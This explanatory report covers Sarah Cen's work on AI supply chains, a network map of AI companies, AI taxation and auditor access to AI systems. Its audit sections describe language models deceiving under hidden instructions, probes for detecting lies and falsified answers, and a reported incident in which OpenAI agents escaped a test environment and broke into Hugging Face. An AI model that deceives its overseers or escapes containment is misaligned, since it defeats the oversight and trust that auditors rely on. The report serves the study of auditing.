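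With a stronger upstream penalty, the best available downstream model was less accurate at a given fairness gap. The upstream penalty affected this trade-off between accuracy and fairness more than the downstream developer's choice of penalty did. Matching the two kinds of penalty brought no consistent benefit.

Some of these results follow from the experiment's design. Fine-tuning changed only the last layer of the network, so the downstream developer could not learn new features. A developer who retrained the whole model would probably have more freedom. The data also made it hard to narrow the fairness gap without losing accuracy. Two-thirds of the pictures with water in the background showed water birds, against half of those with land, so even a perfect classifier would have a gap of 17 percentage points. When Hopkins and colleagues instead compared false positive rates, which a perfect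 classifier equalises, fairness and accuracy conflicted less. They do not conclude that upstream developers should ignore fairness, because downstream developers would inherit that choice too.

### Mapping who depends on whom

Both case studies use invented chains. Studying real ones requires finding out who supplies whom, and companies rarely publish a full list. In a May 2025 talk, also called *AI Supply Chains*, Cen gave four reasons to trace these links: a single failure can spread, power can accumulate, responsibility can become hard to assign, and staff movements can reveal shortages and conflicts of interest.

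The map appeared in November 2026. Its nodes are organisations, and its links include supply, investment, ownership and partnership. Cen and colleagues started from 36 providers of large models and searched Google for news of each one's deals, month by month from November 2022. They then used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to extract all the relationships it could find in the pages. This produced a collection of over 13,000 documents. After merging variant names and dropping rarely mentioned organisations, they had a network of 4,520 actors and 37,472 links.

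One loop in the map runs through four organisations. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, MGX invested in OpenAI, and OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Such circular financing can inflate the apparent value of all the organisations involved, though a loop in the map does not prove that it has.

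Google has the most links (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cen and colleagues also rank organizations by how far upstream they are, using a score that accounts for the direction of supply. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranks first on this score, followed by other suppliers of chips and computing power, while government agencies and companies such as Uber rank near the bottom.

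Cen and colleagues measured concentration using established links between companies. The last column below converts a standard index of market concentration into the number of equally connected companies that would give the same score.

| Part of the network | Companies | Links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 72.8% | 83.1 |
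| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration is rising even as more companies join. Two of their measures support this, including the share held by the top 10%. But the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which means that links are spread more evenly. Both can happen at once if many small companies with one or two links enter the network. The evidence therefore better supports a growing gap between large and small companies than increasing dominance by the very largest.

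To find chokepoints, they divided the network into clusters of organisations that deal mostly with one another and counted each actor's links to other clusters. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic again ranked highest. In computing and hardware, NVIDIA had 165 such links and the runner-up, AMD, had 48. This measure shows how widely a failure could spread, but not whether customers could switch to another supplier. TSMC ranks only eighth, behind Intel, although much of the industry depends on its factories. A supplier with a few very large customers can be a chokepoint without having many links.

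The starting list also shapes the results. The fifteen most connected actors are all among the 36 companies that Cen and colleagues searched for by name, or belong to the same groups as those companies. Some would surely lead any such ranking, but the data company Snowflake might not have come eighth if the search had started with chip makers or hospitals. Cen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and others: the sources are mostly in English, they ran the searches from San Francisco, and private deals are missing. About 80% of the links each appear in only one document.

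They checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and fully verified 45. They could no longer check the sources for four of the other five, and the fifth was marked as proposed when the deal was already established. That is a good result for automated extraction, but the check covered only names, type and status. It did not cover the direction of supply, which the upstream ranking depends on, and it could not reveal links that the search had missed.

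### Advice to California

Four of Cen's co-authors on the map, Lindsey Gailmard, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho and Percy Liang, had already advised the state of California with Cen. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert guidance in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025), published in response in June 2025, favoured transparency about safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and outside assessment, but did not endorse any particular bill.

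Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, drew on the report when he expanded a newer bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require outside audits.

The report's link to the law is therefore strong, but Cen's is much weaker. The report had three leaders, two lead writers and five senior advisers, among them Ho and Liang. The credits list Cen in another group, responsible for writing and editing. They do not attribute any recommendation to Cen, and no legislator is on record as having adopted one of Cen's.

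### Taxing AI

Companies in the supply chain can also impose costs on people who never bought anything from them. In Ohio, where data centres have multiplied, the utility AEP told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from those centres. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) considers whether taxes could help with such harms.

They see three purposes for such a tax. It can discourage a harmful activity by making it more expensive. It can also pay for oversight, which is short of money. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation was due to receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. Fees on tobacco companies already help fund tobacco regulation. Finally, a tax can compensate people harmed by AI, such as residents with higher bills or workers who lose their jobs. These aims can conflict, because a tax raises less revenue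 as it discourages the activity being taxed.

Data centres are their most detailed case, and the difficulty is choosing what to tax in the supply chain. A charge on each token (the unit of text that a language model processes) would cover the use of AI but not the training of new models. A sales tax on rented computing power would cover training too, but large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. A tax on the electricity and water that data centres use would be the hardest to avoid, and utilities already meter both. At a hypothetical rate of one cent per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing a steady 100 megawatts would owe about $8.8 million a year.

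The choice of what to tax also affects behaviour. Taxing electricity use encourages efficiency, while taxing reserved capacity encourages accurate forecasts of demand. Forecasts matter because utilities build for the demand they expect and may spread the cost over all customers if that demand doesn't arrive. Ohio has addressed this without a tax by requiring large data centres to pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years.

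An electricity tax also falls on data centres that have little to do with AI. AI and non-AI uses are difficult to separate, and a company could relabel its work to avoid the tax. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing all the data-centre activity of any firm that advertises an AI product. This would discourage exaggerated claims about AI, but it would also reward firms for keeping quiet about the AI they use.

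Faivre and Cen argue that even if companies pass the tax on to customers, higher prices can be part of the remedy because they reduce demand. This works less well if the cost falls on poorer users or small firms, which they accept might happen. They also concede that a tax could slow innovation, that companies could move their computing to another state or country, and that lobbyists could weaken the law before it passed. In response, they propose aiming taxes at specific harms and coordinating them across borders. They do not recommend a particular tax or rate, so it remains unclear whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks.

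In the United States, a tax has a political advantage over other rules because Congress can pass it by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Faivre and Cen thank the staff of Senator Elizabeth Warren, who has called for an AI tax, for comments on the paper. The acknowledgment shows that they had contact with her office, but not that the paper has changed anyone's position.

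For some harms, they doubt that a tax is right even in principle. A price on discrimination or loss of privacy would let a company treat violations as a business expense, and there may be no payment that comes close to making up for what the victim has lost.

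## What auditors need to test an AI system

A tax could pay for oversight, but auditors also need access to the systems they test. Companies have reasons to refuse, since access can expose trade secrets and personal data and help attackers find weaknesses. In three papers between 2024 and 2026, Cen and various co-authors asked how much a company must share before an outsider can test its AI system properly.

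### Four kinds of access

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare four things a company could let an auditor examine: the training data, the training procedure, the design of the untrained model and the finished model.

Auditors can spot bad decisions early by examining the training procedure. Around 2017, Facebook's news feed counted emoji reactions five times as heavily as likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only in 2021, from a whistleblower. An auditor who had seen the weighting in 2017 could have asked Facebook to justify it.

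The training data, the training procedure and the model's design do not determine how a model will behave. Developers can train two models on the same data and get systems that differ in accuracy and fairness. Cen and Alur conclude that an auditor needs access to the finished model, and that black-box access is the minimum. With stronger forms of access, an auditor can see the probabilities behind each output or all of the model's internal values. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

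Black-box access reveals little about how a system works, and it lets the auditor reuse a test after the company changes the model's architecture and try cases that have not come up yet. But such a test cannot show what the developers intended, which matters in much of American law, or how to fix a fault. A company could also recognise an auditor's queries and give them better answers, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. Cen and Alur list manipulation among the problems for future work, and Cen returned to it in 2026.

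### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g, which is zero or negative when the system f complies. If a hiring tool may favour one sex by at most 10 percentage points, g(f) is the gap minus 10. The auditor then chooses between two hypotheses:

H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the system complies)

H₁: g(f) > 0 (the system does not comply)

H₀ stands unless the evidence against it is strong, so it works like a legal presumption. An auditor can also swap the two hypotheses and presume a violation. Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The gap is 5 points, with a standard error of about 7. If the auditor presumes compliance, the tool passes. If the auditor presumes a violation, the company has to show that the true gap is below 10 points, and this sample is too small to show that at the usual 5% level. With the same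 rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the tool passes under either presumption.

The presumption therefore affects what companies disclose. A company has reason to share little data when it benefits from doubt, and more when it must prove its case. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. Its rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant", but they do not specify which hypothesis the auditor should start from. A statistical test can reject its starting hypothesis but cannot confirm it. If the auditor presumes compliance and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce the significant result that the rules seem to require.

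### Twelve language models and one election

*Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) shows what an auditor can learn from queries alone. The researchers wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 versions, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat". They put most of these to 12 models almost daily from 23 July to 12 November. They collected more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The queries cost about $33,500, not counting research credits from OpenAI and Google.

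The main finding is that models changed during the campaign, sometimes abruptly and without a known reason. Even some models with no internet access and randomness set to zero changed. A shift in GPT-4o's answers on 2 October coincided with a new version of the model. Cen and colleagues could not explain another shift, on 3 September, that affected several Claude and GPT models. Most of the changes were small differences in wording that persisted across questions.

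Many models refused to predict the winner, so the researchers also asked them to predict exit poll results for all voters and for each candidate's supporters. The implied winner was the candidate whose supporters' predicted answers were closest to those of all voters. GPT-4o's implied forecasts contradicted one another, with its answers on taxes and inflation pointing to Trump and those on education and immigration pointing to Harris.

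Query access was enough to detect these changes and contradictions, but not to find their causes. The researchers used the companies' programming interfaces because usage limits and personalised answers made the public chatbots impractical to study. The chatbots can have different instructions and safeguards from the interfaces, so voters may have seen different answers.

### Proving that a fairer model exists

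Under American employment law, a rejected applicant can challenge a hiring tool that disadvantages a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. The applicant first shows the disparity, and the employer can reply that the tool serves a real business need. To win, the applicant must then prove that the employer could have used a "less discriminatory alternative", an equally useful model with less disparity. Taken literally, this means that if nobody has built such a model, the applicant must train one that matches the company's commercial model without access to its data or computers.

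Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, argue that it should be enough to show that there is a fairer model that performs equally well. They describe each model by its fairness gap and its loss (a measure of prediction error). The lowest loss achievable at each fairness gap forms a curve, the Pareto frontier. If the employer's model lies well above the curve, a fairer model could achieve the same loss.

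Tracing the curve directly would mean training many large models, which costs even more than training one. Cen and colleagues instead derived a scaling law, a formula for predicting the frontier of large models from that of small ones. Let Δ be the fairness gap, N the number of parameters in the model and D the number of training examples. Slightly rearranged, their law is

loss(Δ) = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + C₅ S(u), where u = C₇ − Δ

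S(u) = C₆ [−ln(1 − u) + u/(2(1 − u))] + (1 − C₆) [−ln u + (1 − u)/(2u)]

The sizes of the model and its training set appear only in the second and third terms, so a larger model lowers the whole curve without changing its shape. The shape comes from S(u), and a claimant can learn it from small models. Under the assumptions of the proof, C₇ is the average prediction for the favoured group and u is the average for the other group. Narrowing the gap between these averages moves u towards C₇ and away from the value that best fits the data, which raises the loss.

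In an invented example, C₅ = 0.2, C₆ = 0.5 and C₇ = 0.8, and the first three terms add up to 0.10 for a model of the employer's size.

| Fairness gap | Lowest loss predicted by the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.10 | 0.39 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

If the employer's model has a gap of 0.30 and a loss of 0.40, the formula predicts that a model with a gap of 0.10 could have a slightly lower loss. But closing the gap entirely would make predictions worse.

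To find the constants, the claimant trains small models with different penalties on the fairness gap, plots them and fits the formula to the best ones. Seven models are enough in principle, one for each constant. The claimant then puts the N and D of the employer's model into the formula. The employer has to supply those two numbers, some test data and a small sample of training data, but doesn't have to give access to the model.

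Cen and colleagues tested the law on 10,000 synthetic cases with 20 features each. They trained models of several sizes under 100 different penalties, three times each, and found one set of constants that roughly matched the frontiers at every size. They did not vary the amount of data or use real hiring records. Several sets of constants fitted about equally well, which is a problem for extrapolation because curves that nearly match for small models may differ for large ones.

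Cen and colleagues argue that any error should favour the employer, because training never finds the best models and the formula gives an upper bound on the loss. But they also suggest that claimants might fit the curve below all the observed points, which would make the estimate less favourable to the employer. A poor extrapolation could favour either side. A court might still insist on seeing an actual alternative. If so, they hope the estimate would at least help the claimant obtain more data or access.

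### Measuring what access is worth

The 2025 method uses calculation instead of access to answer one legal question. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) ask more generally when an auditor can make up for a lack of one resource with more of another.

They start by choosing an audit task and a way to score the auditor. A small neural network, the probe, plays the auditor: it takes whatever the auditor can see and returns a verdict. They train it on cases with known answers and score it on new ones. They then repeat this for every combination of three resources:

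- **Access** starts with the model's output. The next level adds the raw scores or probabilities behind it, and further levels add the hidden layers (the model's intermediate calculations), starting with the one nearest the output.
- **Data** is the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Compute** is the number of parameters in the probe.

Finally, they draw lines through the combinations of resources that give equally good audits, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from high access and little data to low access and much data, the auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other. If more of a resource never improves the audit, the auditor has no reason to bargain for it.

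| Task | Systems audited | Data | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect falsified answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

This procedure is for researchers, who can see inside the models and already know the right answers. Another kind of auditor might do better than the probe with the same resources. But the contour charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, so they overstate how well the probe would work for an auditor with a single attempt.

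### Fairness gaps and falsified answers

More access hardly helped in measuring fairness gaps, cutting the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. With the larger probes, more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. The gap compares average outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. The difficulty is sampling error. If half of each group gets a yes, subtracting one group's average from the other's gives a typical error of 0.5 with four queries and 0.1 with 100.

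The need for compute may come partly from the choice of method. Subtracting averages takes no training, while the researchers trained the probe on more than 1,000 other classifiers whose gaps they knew. A real auditor would rarely have such a collection.

In the second task, a dishonest developer receives one query but returns the model's answer to another. Goyal and colleagues chose the substitute query so that it reversed the model's decision but left its confidence about the same. They scored the probe by AUROC, which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

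With access to only the outputs, the probe scored about 0.50 regardless of how much data or compute it had, because a yes or no looks the same whichever input produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and preserves more information about it. More queries helped only when the probe had access to more than the output, and only up to about 100 queries per model.

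This result undermines the 2024 paper's claim that black-box results are sure to be faithful, at least when the developer relays the answers. But the simulated developer carelessly handed over the unaltered internal values for the wrong input. A more careful developer might falsify those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder. An auditor who could run the model independently would not have to trust the developer's answers.

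Both of these tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs and three hidden layers, trained on synthetic data. The results are plausible for models of this kind, but they do not show how many queries or layers an auditor would need for a commercial system.

### Catching a language model in a lie

The third task used real language models from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, an existing collection of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model follows the instruction to deceive and answers incorrectly about a statement it otherwise judges correctly. The probe's input includes the question and the reply but not the instruction.

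Goyal and colleagues report these average AUROC scores, except that the first entry is calculated from the gain they give for extra data:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

If a company refuses to show any hidden layers but provides 3,000 transcripts instead of 100, the auditor can do almost as well as with one layer and 100 transcripts. If a score of 0.90 is good enough, the company and the auditor can negotiate over which to provide. To reach 0.98, the auditor needs both the layer and the extra transcripts. A probe with a score of 0.90 misorders one pair in ten, compared with one in fifty at 0.98.

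The layer nearest the output also provides nearly all the benefit. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less on average, so a company might satisfy this auditor without giving access to the whole model. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. But the trade-off between access and other resources depends on the model. The probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral's model using only the text of the replies. On Mistral's model, deeper layers kept helping, and extra data could make up for missing access.

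The probe may be detecting the instruction to deceive rather than the lie itself. Only the language model was given that instruction, but its hidden layer may carry traces of it, as Goyal and colleagues acknowledge. This would help explain why the probes did much worse on unfamiliar lies, such as a model falsely denying that it knows the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on new kinds.

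For one new kind of lie, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Meta's and Mistral's models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the results on new lies slightly worse, and more access did the same for some lies. The trade-off in the table therefore holds only if the auditor has examples of the kind of lie to look for. Lies are also rarer in ordinary use than in this test. If only one reply in a thousand were a lie, most of the replies a probe flagged would be honest, even with an AUROC of 0.98.

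### Access and secrecy in late 2026

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) called for more access than Cen and Alur did. The two positions are compatible, because the minimum access Cen and Alur described may still be too little for a rigorous audit. The 2026 results support Casper and colleagues on falsified answers and on detecting familiar kinds of lies. They do not support requiring internal access for every audit, since the fairness audits did nearly as well without it.

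Companies have started to give some outsiders much more than black-box access. An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, ideally with the access of an employee. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic admitted six people from the nonprofit METR in October and cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive.

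The same secrecy can limit what evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication, and that what they consider trade secrets can overlap with evidence of risk. METR could freely share the broadest conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Goyal and colleagues measure how well an auditor can reach a verdict, not whether anyone else can check it.

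Deep access is also not yet the norm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that these fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised.

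In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during development, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has been working to become an embedded evaluator itself. The three tasks in Goyal and colleagues' 2026 paper do not cover evidence about development or company procedures, though Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could extend their procedure to internal documents and logs.

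Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their results suggest that outsiders with enough queries could check fairness gaps, while embedded evaluators could look for falsified answers and deception. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks companies to admit several evaluating organisations and let them keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.
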